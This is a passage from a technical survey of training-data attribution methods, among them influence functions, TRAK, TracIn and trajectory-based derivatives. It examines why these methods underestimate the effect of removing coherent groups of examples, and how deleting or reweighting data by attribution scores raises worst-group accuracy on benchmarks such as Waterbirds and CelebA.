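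For squared loss the error terms vanish, so this result applies directly to the running example. There λ is 1 and $\sigma_{\max}$ is about 101, which makes C about 102. The actual effect of removing majority examples ranges from 1.01 times the estimate for one example to 20 times for all 95. The condition holds, but such a wide cone puts almost no constraint on how removals rank by effect. For instance, removing two minority examples changes the minority score only a fifth as much as removing 90 majority examples (0.136 compared with 0.669), but the influence function estimates that it changes the score nearly twice as much (0.125 compared with 0.067).

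The cones in the experiments were also wide, yet the sets lay close to a single curve. The researchers could not explain this and suggested that real data might have a property their theory does not capture.

Influence functions consistently underestimated the effect of removals that raised the loss on a test example, but not of removals that lowered it, which matters for anyone repairing a model. A convex loss curves upwards, so a straight-line extrapolation predicts too small a rise and too large a fall. When a removal lowers the loss, this error counteracts the usual underestimate of how far the parameters move. In the running example, the underestimate of parameter movement is much the larger error. Removing 90 majority examples lowers the squared loss on a minority example by 1.67, but the influence function predicts a fall of 0.21. The estimate is too small by a factor of about 8, compared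 with 10 for the score itself.

### Two counterexamples

The researchers also constructed datasets in which the ranking fails. One contained 120 examples from two overlapping Gaussian classes in 60 dimensions. For every pair of examples, the researchers compared the parameter change estimated by the influence function with the one given by a Newton step, then kept the 120 pairs for which the two directions differed most. They then solved for a test input on which the two estimates were nearly uncorrelated and, for some pairs, had opposite signs. Because the researchers chose both the pairs and the test input to produce this result, it proves only that such failures are possible.

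The other counterexample is closer to masking. Its data are many copies of four distinct points, with two points from opposite classes on each of two perpendicular axes. Removing copies of one point always has a larger effect than the influence function estimates. But the size of the error depends on how much data remains along the same axis, and the researchers could control the error separately for each axis by moving the points. As a result, a set with a low estimated effect could have a large actual effect. The running example is similarly unequal, with 19 times as many majority examples as minority examples, so an engineer can remove far more majority examples and cause a far larger error.

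### What later theory explains

In the same experiments, Newton steps were much more accurate than influence functions on most of the datasets tested. This suggests that most of influence functions' error came from ignoring the curvature lost when examples are removed. Existing proofs could not explain the difference because they relied on the loss curving strongly everywhere and gave very loose error bounds in high dimensions.

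Rubinstein and Hopkins require strong curvature only near the Newton step. For logistic regression with d Gaussian features, n training examples and k removed examples, they prove that the errors in the parameters scale as follows, up to logarithmic factors.

| | Random sets | Worst-case sets |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the Newton step | $kd/n^2$ | $(k^2+kd)/n^2$ |
| Gap between influence function and Newton step | $(k^{3/2}d^{1/2}+k^{1/2}d^{3/2})/n^2$ | $(k^2+k^{1/2}d^{3/2})/n^2$ |

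When d is much larger than k, the gap exceeds the Newton step's error, so the Newton step is closer to retraining. This answers the question that the 2019 experiments left open. But for worst-case sets with k much larger than d, both rates are $k^2/n^2$, so the theorem doesn't show which method is closer.

The rates also help explain why influence functions are accurate on random sets. Removing k random examples moves the parameters by roughly $\sqrt{kd}/n$, so the influence function's relative error is about $(k+d)/n$. If a set contains 1% of the data and there are few features, the error should be about 1%.

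The theorem does not cover the removal of a majority. It assumes that k and d are much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$, which for 10,000 training examples means removing far fewer than 100. It also assumes Gaussian features, with no rare group or spurious feature. Rubinstein and Hopkins say they chose this simple setting so that they could calculate the rates exactly.

### The linear datamodeling score

Researchers who develop attribution methods often compare them by the *linear datamodeling score*, which Park and colleagues introduced along with TRAK. It measures how well a method's scores predict the outputs of models trained on random parts of the data:

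1. Draw m random subsets $R_1,\dots,R_m$ of the training data, all of the same size, such as half of the data.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output on a test example z. For neural networks, average over several training runs.
3. For each subset, add up the scores $\tau_i(z)$ that the method gives to the training examples in it. A positive score must mark an example whose presence raises the output.
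4. Calculate the Spearman correlation between these sums and the recorded outputs:

$$\mathrm{LDS}(z)=\rho\left(\Big\{\sum_{i\in R_j}\tau_i(z)\Big\}_{j=1}^m,\ \big\{f(z;\theta(R_j))\big\}_{j=1}^m\right).$$

5. Average the result over many test examples.

A strength of the score is that it tests predictions against actual retraining, but the random subsets it uses keep roughly the same mixture of examples as the full data. If ten outliers determine the result, as in Huang and colleagues' data with 1,010 points, only about one random half in 1,000 excludes all ten. A researcher who trains on 100 random halves will probably not see what happens without the outliers.

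In the running example, the influence function gets a perfect linear datamodeling score. Every random half contains between 45 and 50 majority examples and between zero and five minority examples, and the number of minority examples determines the minority score:

| Minority examples in the half | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority score estimated by the influence function | −0.86 | −0.80 | −0.73 | −0.67 | −0.60 | −0.54 |
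| Minority score after refitting | −0.96 | −0.85 | −0.75 | −0.66 | −0.58 | −0.50 |

The two rows have the same order, so the correlation is 1, as it is for majority inputs. The sizes are also fairly accurate. But all these models misclassify the minority group, so the test never includes a removal that repairs the failure.

Training on smaller random subsets would hardly help. With subsets of ten examples, the model would classify the minority group correctly only if the subset contained all five minority examples, which happens about once in 300,000 draws.

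Averaging over test examples can also hide a low score on a small group, just as average accuracy can. The definition allows researchers to report the score for each group, but the test would still not include removing coherent groups of training examples.

Hu and colleagues object that the score relies on additivity, the assumption that the effects of individual examples add up. They question whether a high score shows that a method attributes behaviour well or only that it fits this assumption. They acknowledge that the score is useful but want measures that reflect how an example's influence depends on the rest of the data. A Newton step for a whole set, for instance, has no fixed single-example scores to add up.

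The objection to assuming that training examples' effects add up is strongest for sets of similar examples. On random subsets, the assumption can be a good approximation, as *Datamodels* showed on CIFAR-10. High average agreement with retraining on random subsets is evidence that a method predicts the effects of random changes to the training data. An engineer who plans to remove most of one group needs evidence that the method predicts the effects of that kind of removal.

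### Ranking well while misjudging size

Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, examined what gets lost when influence scores are added up. They used a logistic regression for dogs and fish, a small network for handwritten digits and ResNet9, a convolutional network, for CIFAR-10. For each model and removal size, they drew 100 random sets and predicted how removing each would change the loss on 100 individual test examples. (The "groups" in the title are sets of removed examples.)

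For their reference, they started from the finished model rather than retraining from scratch. They set the weight of the removed examples' loss to zero and searched for new parameters, while keeping the model's outputs and parameters close to the original ones. Earlier work had found that influence estimates for neural networks match this adjustment better than they match leave-one-out retraining. The study therefore isolates the error of the linear approximation, but for the two neural networks it does not measure the actual effect of removing the data.

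Choi and colleagues reported $R^2$ as well as the Spearman correlation. $R^2$ is 1 minus the sum of squared errors divided by the variation in the reference values, so it falls when predictions are too large or too small, even if their order is perfect. For the digit network, removing 30% of the data instead of 1% reduced the median Spearman correlation only from 0.999 to 0.992, while the median $R^2$ fell from 0.990 to 0.921. For ResNet9, with 1% removed, the median Spearman correlation was 0.986 and the median $R^2$ was 0.891.

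The paper also proposes a warning sign for inaccurate sums, which is the variance of the individual influence scores within a set. A sum near zero can come from many weak effects or from strong effects that cancel, and the variance distinguishes the two. Across random sets of the same size, the variance correlated with the squared error of the sum, but the correlation weakened as the sets grew:

| Model | 1% removed | 20% removed | 50% removed |
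|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, dogs and fish | 0.865 | 0.475 | 0.140 |
| Small network, digits | 0.701 | 0.340 | 0.121 |
| ResNet9, CIFAR-10 | 0.525 | 0.190 | 0.145 |

So the warning sign is least informative for the largest removals, where the linear approximation is likely to be least reliable. It would also miss masking among identical examples. In the running example, the majority examples all have the same influence score, so the variance of their scores is zero no matter how large the error in the sum is.

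Choi and colleagues' correction would work better there. Their method divides a set into clusters, then reweights each cluster's estimated contribution using the curvature of the removed examples, whereas rescaled influence functions correct each example separately. For identical examples, one cluster is enough, and a short calculation shows that the method gives the exact factor of ten. In the dog and fish experiment with 30% removed, a single weight raised the median $R^2$ from 0.862 to 0.891, and two clusters raised it to 0.945.

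The clusters also show why groups need separate measurements. In one set of 6,000 digit images, the method put three images in one cluster and the other 5,997 in another. For several digits, the two clusters had opposite effects on the loss, which a score for average test loss would add together.

### A test for group-specific accuracy

A test of whether attribution works for a failing group should include the removals that an engineer might actually make. Researchers could run it as follows:

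1. Define the groups and choose a smooth target for each, such as its average loss, before calculating any scores.
2. Choose coherent sets to remove, including increasing shares of the majority examples, all the minority examples, clusters of similar inputs and mixtures of these. Add random sets of the same sizes for comparison.
3. Estimate the effect of each removal on every group.
4. Retrain without each set, using several random seeds for neural networks.
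5. For each group, report the estimated and actual effects, the ratio between them and the number of wrong signs, together with the rank correlation and the group's accuracy after retraining.

Testing on clusters found without influence scores is particularly important, because masking can give every member of an influential set a low score. Methods designed to represent interactions between examples need the same test, since they may also be accurate on random sets but fail on coherent ones.

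We can run a small version of the test on the running example. The first set below contains the examples left out of a typical random half of the data.

| Examples removed | Minority score, estimated change | Minority score, actual change | Majority score, estimated change | Majority score, actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 majority, 2 minority | −0.090 | −0.084 | −0.018 | −0.032 |
| 25 majority | +0.019 | +0.025 | −0.023 | −0.030 |
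| 90 majority | +0.067 | +0.669 | −0.082 | −0.818 |
| 90 majority, 2 minority | −0.059 | +0.442 | −0.056 | −0.632 |
| 5 minority | −0.314 | −0.392 | +0.065 | +0.081 |

The Spearman correlation is 0.9 for both groups, within the range the 2019 experiments found on real data, yet the $R^2$ for the minority score is only 0.14. If the engineer removes two minority examples along with 90 majority examples, the influence function predicts harm to the minority group, but that group's score rises by 0.44.

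## Gradient-based scores in neural networks

In the running example, each majority example has a low influence score because the model already fits it closely. A neural network can fit its training data far more closely than this small regression does, so a score calculated from the finished network may be close to zero for the examples from which it learned a spurious feature. Methods that follow the training run recover part of these examples' influence during training, but they have other errors.

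### Saturation

Most neural classifiers minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p when the network gives probability p to an example's label. In terms of the log-odds u = log(p/(1 − p)), this loss equals log(1 + e⁻ᵘ), and its gradient is

$$\nabla L = -(1-p)\,\nabla u .$$

The factor 1 − p is the classifier's version of a residual. As p approaches 1, the example's gradient shrinks towards zero, which researchers call *saturation*.

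Suppose a finished network gives the correct label a probability of 0.999 for a gull over the ocean and 0.6 for a gull in a bamboo forest. The factors, which are one minus these probabilities, are 0.001 and 0.4. If ∇u has the same length for both photographs, the second has a gradient 400 times as long as the first, and a score based on these gradients will differ by about as much. Early in training, when the network gave the correct label a probability of 0.5 for both photographs, their gradients were equally long. The ocean photograph's gradient shrank almost to zero because the network learned to rely on the water.

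Its tiny score may still be a good estimate of the effect of deleting that one photograph, since many others also show waterbirds over water. The same masking occurred in the regression, but cross-entropy makes the scores of closely fitted examples much smaller than they were there.

The inverse Hessian in an influence function can undo some of this shrinkage, because saturated examples also add little curvature. In logistic regression, an example adds p(1 − p) to the curvature along its own ∇u, and the same is approximately true of networks. Suppose that 95 identical majority examples with p = 0.999 supply all the curvature in one direction, and that ∇u has length 1. The total curvature is 0.095, so the estimated effect of each example on u is 0.001/0.095, or about 1/95, and the saturation cancels out. But if five minority examples with p = 0.6 pull in the opposite direction, they add 5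 × 0.24 = 1.2 to the curvature. The estimate for a majority example then falls to 0.0008, compared with 0.31 for a minority example.

There is some indirect evidence that poorly fitted examples dominate influence scores in practice. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) compared the ten training images that each of two methods ranked as most influential for a test image. Influence functions often returned atypical images that looked like outliers or had a high loss, as earlier studies had also found. Cosine similarity between gradients returned images that looked like the test image.

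Cosine similarity divides each gradient by its length, so the factor 1 − p cancels and a saturated example can rank as high as any other. But the score then depends only on the gradients' directions, not on how far each example moved the parameters.

### Checkpoints and ensembles

TracIn avoids part of the problem by using gradients from earlier in training. For a training example z, a test example z′ and checkpoints θ₁ to θ_K with step sizes η₁ to η_K, its score is

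$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z,z') = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\eta_k\,\nabla L(z,\theta_k)^{\top}\nabla L(z',\theta_k).$$

To see the effect on the two gulls, suppose there are three checkpoints and only the training example's factor 1 − p changes between them. The network first learns to rely on the background, which lowers p for the gull in the forest. It later fits that photograph by other means.

| | Early | Middle | Final | Sum of factors |
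|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gull over the ocean: probability | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.999 | |
| Gull over the ocean: factor | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.601 |
| Gull in the forest: probability | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | |
| Gull in the forest: factor | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.7 |

The forest photograph now scores about 3 times as high as the ocean photograph instead of 400 times. But without the early checkpoint, the sums are 0.101 and 1.2, and the ratio rises to 12. If a network learns a spurious feature in the first few hundred steps, checkpoints from the end of each pass through the data could miss most of the learning.

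The running example shows a similar change. If we train its model by gradient descent from zero weights, each majority example initially lowers the minority score almost exactly as much as each minority example raises it. At the fitted weights, a majority example's effect on that score is one-eighteenth the size of a minority example's.

TRAK uses finished models only. Park and colleagues take the log-odds as the model's output and compress its gradient for each training example into a short vector φᵢ. If Φ is the matrix with these vectors as rows, and φ(z) is the vector for the test example, a single model gives training example i the score

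$$\tau_i(z) = \phi(z)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i).$$

The factor 1 − pᵢ comes from the training example. The test example has no such factor because the target is its log-odds rather than its loss. The matrix omits the weights p(1 − p) that appear in the Hessian of a logistic regression, so its inverse cannot cancel the small factor of a saturated example, even when there are 95 identical ones.

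With several models, TRAK averages the factors and the rest of the formula separately, then multiplies the two averages. Each model can train on a random part of the data, such as half. About half of the models then train without a given example, and its factor in those models measures how well they predict it anyway.

Averaging over networks that each train on half the data helps with examples that a network has memorised, but probably not with a redundant majority. Suppose a network gives a minority photograph a probability of 0.999 if it trained on the photograph and 0.5 if it did not. The average factor is about 0.25, far above the 0.001 that a network trained on all the data would give. For a majority photograph, the probability might fall only from 0.999 to 0.998, because the network still learns to use the background from the other half of the majority, and the average factor is then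 0.0015. Like the leverage correction, training on half the data accounts for an example's effect on its own fit, but not for the effect of similar examples.

TRAK can rank majority examples against one another despite saturation, and D3M has used TRAK scores to choose which examples to delete. But the factors make it hard to compare majority examples with minority ones, or to add up the scores of a whole majority.

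### Differentiating through the training run

Another approach is to calculate how a small change at one step of training would affect the final network. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, analyse a method called SGD-influence, after stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the parameters using one small batch of examples at a time. The method estimates what would happen to the target f after T steps if example z had been missing from the batch at step s:

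$$\eta_s\,\nabla f(\theta_T)^{\top}\left[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_t H_t)\right]\nabla L(z,\theta_s).$$

Here H_t is the Hessian of the loss on the batch at step t. The formula uses the example's gradient from the step at which the network trained on it, so later saturation does not shrink that gradient. Each factor in the product then carries the resulting parameter change forward by one step. In directions of high curvature, these factors shrink the change, because later batches pull the parameters back toward where they would have been without the example.

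This correction is large in the running example. Suppose gradient descent starts from zero weights and halves the error in the steepest direction at each step. If we leave one majority example out of the first step only, less than 1% of the resulting change in the minority score remains ten steps later, because the other majority examples have moved the weights to nearly the same place. TracIn would count the example's full effect at the first step. Differentiation through training subtracts whatever the later steps erase, so it again gives a redundant majority example a low score.

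In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues prove that the derivative through training tends to the influence function plus a component in directions where the training loss is flat. The result assumes that stochastic gradient descent converges to a local minimum with suitably decreasing step sizes, and that several technical conditions hold. For generalised linear models, such as linear and logistic regression, the extra component is zero, so following the whole training run eventually gives the same scores as the influence function, with the same masking.

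The same limitation applies to exact derivatives. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) describes MAGIC, a method that differentiates a prediction's loss backwards through the entire training run with respect to the weight of every training example. The paper reports that earlier work found MAGIC's predictions of the effect of removing data nearly perfect. But MAGIC still predicts the effect of removing a set of examples by adding up their derivatives. In the running example, it would underestimate the effect of removing 90 majority examples by a factor of ten, as the influence function does.

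For each target, MAGIC requires one backward pass through training, which takes about as much compute as training the model. Chen and colleagues point out that a single pass can handle any weighted combination of predictions. An engineer could therefore attribute a group's average loss in one pass instead of one per test example. Chen and colleagues' methods use such combinations to approximate the scores for many separate predictions from a few passes. They evaluate one of these methods with the linear datamodeling score, which does not test for masking.

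Trajectory-based methods that need less compute also make approximation errors. Deng and colleagues measured these by leaving an example out of one training step, repeating the rest of the run, and comparing the change in validation loss with the estimate. They found that much of the error came from applying a formula for plain gradient descent to networks trained with AdamW. This optimiser, which is standard for modern networks, averages gradients over past steps and rescales the update for each parameter. Deng and colleagues derived a version that includes both operations. The table gives the Spearman correlation between estimated and measured effects at the highest and lowest learning rates they tested.

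| Network and data | Learning rate | Formula for SGD | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
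| | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Most of the remaining error comes from treating each later update as linear. The error per step grows with the learning rate and accumulates over the remaining steps. The estimates are least reliable for the earliest steps, but they rank the examples in the last few batches almost perfectly. If a network learns a spurious feature early, the method would be least accurate when the majority examples have most of their effect.

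That last point is an inference, because Deng and colleagues studied attribution in general and did not measure any group's error. Their reference value also differs from the actual effect defined earlier, since they left an example out of a single step rather than the whole dataset.

### Damping, unfinished training and random seeds

Influence functions for neural networks need further adjustments because the loss is not convex. The Hessian may have negative eigenvalues, which mean the parameters are not at a minimum, or eigenvalues near zero, which make its inverse very large. Researchers usually add a positive number λ to every eigenvalue, a step called *damping*.

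Damping reduces scores most in directions of low curvature, so it can bring saturation back. For 95 identical examples that supplied all the curvature, the inverse Hessian cancelled their small factors and left each with an estimated effect of about 0.0105. Setting λ = 1 raises the total curvature from 0.095 to 1.095 and lowers the estimate to 0.0009. If λ is much larger than all the eigenvalues, the Hessian hardly matters and the influence function ranks examples by the dot products of their gradients.

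Training often ends before a network reaches a minimum. Wei and colleagues note that training it further on the same data would then change its outputs even if nobody removed an example. They therefore compare further training with and without the example, averaging over several random orders of the data. They tested gradient-based methods against this standard on tables, images and text. Gradient similarity was sometimes very accurate at first but became less so as training continued. Influence functions were more stable but never as accurate as gradient similarity at its best. The tests measured attribution in general and did not focus on a failing group.

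Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that attribution should also predict the random variation between training runs. They treat each trained network as a draw from a distribution and ask how removing data changes that distribution. Fixing the random seed does not solve the problem, because with a fixed batch size, removing one example can shift the others into different batches, and small differences can lead training to a different minimum.

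Their measures of influence include changes in the variance of an output as well as in its mean, which could matter for worst-group accuracy. Suppose every training run gives about 60% accuracy on a minority group, but after a deletion half of the runs give 30% and half give 90%. The average effect is zero, but an engineer who retrains once has an even chance of getting a model with only 30% accuracy on the group.

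### Experiments with known spurious features

Researchers have tested whether attribution reveals spurious features by adding artificial ones to images. In an early study, *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

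They first checked that the networks relied on the signal. They counted a network as spurious if adding the signal to images it had assigned to other classes switched its prediction to the marked class more than 85% of the time. They then trained a logistic regression to imitate the network and calculated influence functions on the regression, because influence estimates for deep networks can be inaccurate.

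When a test image contained the signal, whether the tag, the stripes or the blur, its most influential training images included more with that signal for a spurious network than for a normal one. An engineer who already suspected the signal could therefore confirm it. For test images without the signal, Adebayo and colleagues measured how often the top-ranked training images shared the test image's class, and found no significant difference between normal and spurious networks. For test images with the signal, this measure was higher for spurious networks, so a user who relied on it would trust them more than normal ones.

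The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Those who saw influence rankings gave both normal and spurious networks a median rating of 3 out of 5, even after being warned about possible spurious signals. The study tested whether people and methods could detect reliance on a feature, but not whether the scores predicted a group's error after retraining.

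The requirement that the test image contain the signal is easier to meet when an engineer already knows which group is failing. An image of a misclassified waterbird on land contains the land background that misled the network. The engineer still has to notice that the influential landbird images have this background in common, rather than some other feature.

Bacha and George's experiment seems more encouraging. They fine-tuned a network to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the corner of the training images of sheep. The network then often classified sheep without the square as cows. For one of these errors, the training images with the highest gradient cosine were sheep with the red square.

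However, the researchers appear to have added the square to every training image of a sheep. If so, any influential sheep image would have contained one, and the ranking alone is therefore weak evidence that the method found the spurious feature. A second step provides better evidence by calculating how the score would change if each pixel of the training image changed. The resulting map highlighted the square more than the animal. The experiment also does not show that influence functions or TRAK would have found the same images, because gradient cosine removes the factor 1 − p.

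Their follow-up comes closer to measuring a group's failure. They trained small networks on photographs of dogs, ships and cars, varying the share of dogs with a coloured square from 0% to 100%. As the share rose, accuracy fell on ships with the square and on dogs without it. It fell sooner on the ships, because no ship in the training data had a square. The networks still recognised most dogs without a square until nearly all the training dogs had one.

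For each share of marked dogs, Bacha and George took five ships with the square and found the ten training images whose gradients most opposed each one. As the share rose, a larger proportion of the most important pixels lay inside the square. This links a group's rising error to a visible feature of particular training images. But they did not delete those images and retrain, so it is unknown whether the scores can identify a set of images whose removal repairs the failure.

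### Form and content in language models

In language models, gradient similarity may reflect the form of an example more than its subject. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* by rewriting questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats. The benchmarks covered trivia, reading comprehension, mathematics, science and program execution. The formats fell into three classes: yes-or-no judgments, choices among four labelled options, and structured text.

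They calculated gradients for 64 examples of each of the 35 combinations and compared the average cosine similarity between datasets, after correcting for how much gradients vary within a dataset. Different benchmarks in the same format had a similarity of about 0.4. Two versions of the same benchmark, in formats from different classes, had a similarity near zero, about the same as datasets with nothing in common. The pattern held for models with 1 to 13 billion parameters and from early pretraining to the final instruction-tuned models.

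Kim and colleagues then examined the data selected by LESS, which ranks fine-tuning examples by their gradient cosine with a target benchmark. For a multiple-choice benchmark, examples answered with a letter were 3.7 times as common in the selection as in the pool. For a benchmark that requires step-by-step reasoning, worked solutions were 2.4 times as common. This is not necessarily a mistake because, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, training on the right format can improve a benchmark score. Their study measured gradient similarity and which examples were selected, but it did not retrain models or measure any group's error.

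How well gradient similarity helps diagnose a group's failures depends on their cause. If a model fails on medical questions because its training data contains wrong facts, gradient similarity might return unrelated examples with the same answer format. But this tendency to match on form could help an engineer find a spurious feature that is itself a matter of form, such as a phrase that usually accompanies one answer.

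Even minor rewording can change which examples a method selects. In *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, Gu, Pang and Shen (2026) wrote five versions of the same target examples, changing the wording or format slightly but keeping the content. For each version, they used LESS and TracIn to select the top 5% of the training pool. They measured the overlap between two selections as the number of examples in both divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 48% for LESS and 49% for TracIn with Llama-2-7B, and 40% and 36% with Qwen3-4B. An overlap of 48% means that two selections of equal size share about 65% of their examples.

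Their own method uses gradients from a single layer, chosen because its gradients are strong and change little when the wording changes. It then combines the gradient ranking with a ranking by similarity of meaning. This raised the average overlap to 58% and 49%. Models fine-tuned on its selections also had slightly better average benchmark scores than those fine-tuned on selections from LESS or TracIn, but Gu and colleagues did not test worst-group performance.

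## Attribution tested by raising worst-group accuracy

The most practical test of attribution is to change the training data according to the scores, retrain the model and measure worst-group accuracy. In several studies with neural networks, retraining this way raised worst-group accuracy considerably. Anyone who claims that attribution fails on minority groups has to account for these results.

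### Deleting the examples that harm failing groups

Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, in *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection* (the published version of their D3M preprint), start from a trained classifier and a validation set whose groups are known. D3M then has four steps:

1. Use TRAK to score every training example for every validation example, averaging over 100 trained networks. A positive score marks a training example that raises the log-odds of the correct answer.
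2. Average these scores within each validation group. Write $\tau_{g,i}$ for the average score of training example i for group g.
3. Combine the groups into one score, giving more weight to groups with a higher loss $\ell_g$:

$$A_i=\frac{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}\,\tau_{g,i}}{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}} .$$

4. Delete every training example with a negative $A_i$ and train a new network on the rest.

If two groups have losses of 2.0 and 0.5, the first gets 82% of the weight. Multiplying the losses by a large constant before taking exponentials would put nearly all the weight on the worst group, while multiplying them by zero would weight all groups equally. Jain and colleagues used a constant of 1 and did not tune it.

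They tested D3M on Waterbirds, MultiNLI and two tasks with CelebA portraits. CelebA-Blond is the hair-colour task described earlier. In CelebA-Age, the network has to tell young people from old people, and the training data contain too many young women and old men. The comparison included several other methods:

- JTT ("just train twice") trains one network, then trains another that gives more weight to the examples the first one misclassified.
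- DFR keeps a trained network's features and fits a new last layer to group-balanced validation data.
- GroupDRO, from Sagawa and colleagues' 2019 paper, trains the network to minimise the highest group loss.
- Balanced sampling draws training examples from every group equally often.
- Balanced deletion discards examples at random until all groups are the same size.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

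| Method | Group labels needed | CelebA-Age | CelebA-Blond | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 56.7 | 45.9 | 57.9 | 67.2 |
| Auto-D3M | None | 76.0 | 83.8 | 81.0 | 75.0 |
| JTT | Validation | 61.0 | 81.6 | 63.6 | 72.6 |
| DFR | Validation | 70.4 | 88.4 | 89.0 | 74.7 |
| D3M | Validation | 75.6 | 90.0 | 87.2 | 76.0 |
| Balanced sampling | Training and validation | 75.6 | 88.4 | 81.2 | 68.4 |
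| Balanced deletion | Training and validation | 68.5 | 88.3 | 85.5 | 67.8 |
| GroupDRO | Training and validation | 74.8 | 90.6 | 72.5 | 77.7 |

D3M beat standard training by 9 to 44 points in worst-group accuracy. (For MultiNLI, the paper's appendix gives D3M 75.5% instead of 76.0%.) The mean of the group accuracies also rose, from 78.0% to 81.1% on CelebA-Age and from 83.4% to 91.5% on Waterbirds.

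Among the methods that need group labels only for validation data, D3M did best on every task except Waterbirds, where DFR did better. Jain and colleagues point out that the Waterbirds validation set has 133 examples of the worst group, which DFR trains on directly, while the training set has 56. GroupDRO did better than D3M on MultiNLI and slightly better on CelebA-Blond, but it needs a group label for every training example.

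The ranking of methods may depend on the networks and settings. Jain and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 72.5% for GroupDRO on Waterbirds, while Qiao and colleagues list 91.4%. Even for standard training, the two papers differ by 17 points, perhaps partly because Jain and colleagues used an 18-layer network and Qiao and colleagues used a 50-layer one. Improvements over standard training within one paper are therefore more informative than comparisons between papers.

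### Comparison with balancing and random deletion

Randomly deleting majority examples can alone raise a failing group's accuracy, so D3M might work only because it makes the groups more equal in size. The table partly supports this explanation. Compared with the better of the two balancing methods on each task, D3M tied on CelebA-Age, led by less than two points on CelebA-Blond and Waterbirds, and led by 7.6 points on MultiNLI. On the first three tasks, its main advantage over balancing was that it didn't need group labels for the training data.

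An experiment on CelebA-Age tested the scores more directly. The training set has 40,000 majority and 10,000 minority examples, so balancing it requires 30,000 deletions. Jain and colleagues deleted examples in order of their D3M scores and measured worst-group accuracy along the way. They compared this with deleting the same number of examples at random, either from the whole training set or from the majority only. D3M needed about 10,000 deletions to repair the classifier. (The paper's introduction puts the saving at a factor of 2.4, which would mean about 12,500.)

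Random deletion from the majority already uses the group labels, so D3M's advantage over it must come from differences among majority examples. That advantage is the paper's best evidence that the scores reflect more than each example's group. Jain and colleagues show this comparison for only one dataset, but they repeated it over ten runs.

They also used CelebA's annotations of other attributes to find which kinds of portrait had the lowest scores. Portraits of young people with grey hair and of old people with bushy eyebrows or a five o'clock shadow were among the most harmful. Deleting all the portraits in the five worst categories raised worst-group accuracy from 56.7% to 68.4%, a little over half of D3M's improvement. An engineer can inspect and describe five categories of portrait more easily than a list of 10,000 images.

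Many of these portraits had labelling errors. The paper's example is platinum blond hair annotated as grey, which could not have affected a network trained only on age labels. Wrong age labels could have, because a young man mislabelled as old would count as one of the old men, who are in the majority, but would teach the network the wrong answer for young men.

In the running example, if we introduce such an error by changing one minority example's label from 1 to −1 and refit the model, deleting that example raises the minority score by 0.014, about 23 times as much as deleting one majority example. The mislabelled minority example strengthens the spurious association, whereas a mislabelled majority example weakens it and so can help the minority group. D3M may therefore have repaired CelebA-Age partly by removing label errors, in which case group imbalance was not the only cause of the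 failure.

### Finding the groups from the scores

Auto-D3M works without group labels. Jain and colleagues assume that the network's predictions for a failing group depend on different training examples from its predictions for the rest of the class. For each class, they put the TRAK scores into a matrix with one row per validation example and one column per training example. They find the first principal component, the direction in which the rows vary most, and split the class in two by each validation example's position along it. They choose the dividing point so that the part with lower accuracy contains 35% of the class, then run D3M as if the two parts were known groups.

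Auto-D3M raised worst-group accuracy by 8 to 38 points over standard training and slightly outperformed D3M on CelebA-Age. On MultiNLI, however, it was only partly automatic, because the researchers looked through the principal components and chose one that separated sentences with negation from those without. Someone who did not already suspect negation might have chosen a different component.

Splitting a class this way requires the scores to follow different patterns for different groups, but their magnitudes don't have to be accurate. In the running example, the influence function gives majority examples positive scores for majority inputs and negative scores for minority inputs, and the reverse for minority examples. These scores would make the two kinds of input easy to separate, even though they underestimate the effect of removing 90 majority examples by a factor of ten.

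Jain and colleagues also applied both methods to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with no predefined groups. In several classes, the principal component corresponded to a visible feature, such as whether a person was holding or standing near a tench (a fish). Worst-group accuracy for red wolves, grouped by coat colour, rose from 22.6% to 52.4% with hand-labelled groups and to 39.3% with Auto-D3M. For tench, it rose from 78.1% to 86.9% and 80.0%, respectively. Accuracy over all of ImageNet changed by less than 0.3 percentage points. Each class has only 50 test images, so each group's accuracy is measured on few photographs.

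### Reweighting examples by their influence

Instead of deleting examples, Qiao and colleagues change how much each one counts. Their method, GSR, first trains a network on 90% of the training data without using group labels. It then freezes all the layers except the last and retrains that layer on the remaining 10%, the held-out examples. Half of the original validation set serves as a target set with known groups, and the other half is for choosing the best model. The method repeats the following steps 50 or 100 times:

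1. Fit the last layer to the held-out examples with their current weights.
2. Use influence functions to calculate how a small increase in each held-out example's weight would change the loss on each target group.
3. Average these derivatives over the groups, giving more weight to groups whose loss has been high.
4. Raise the weights of examples that lower this average loss and reduce the weights of those that raise it. Set any negative weights to zero, then rescale the weights so that they add up to one.

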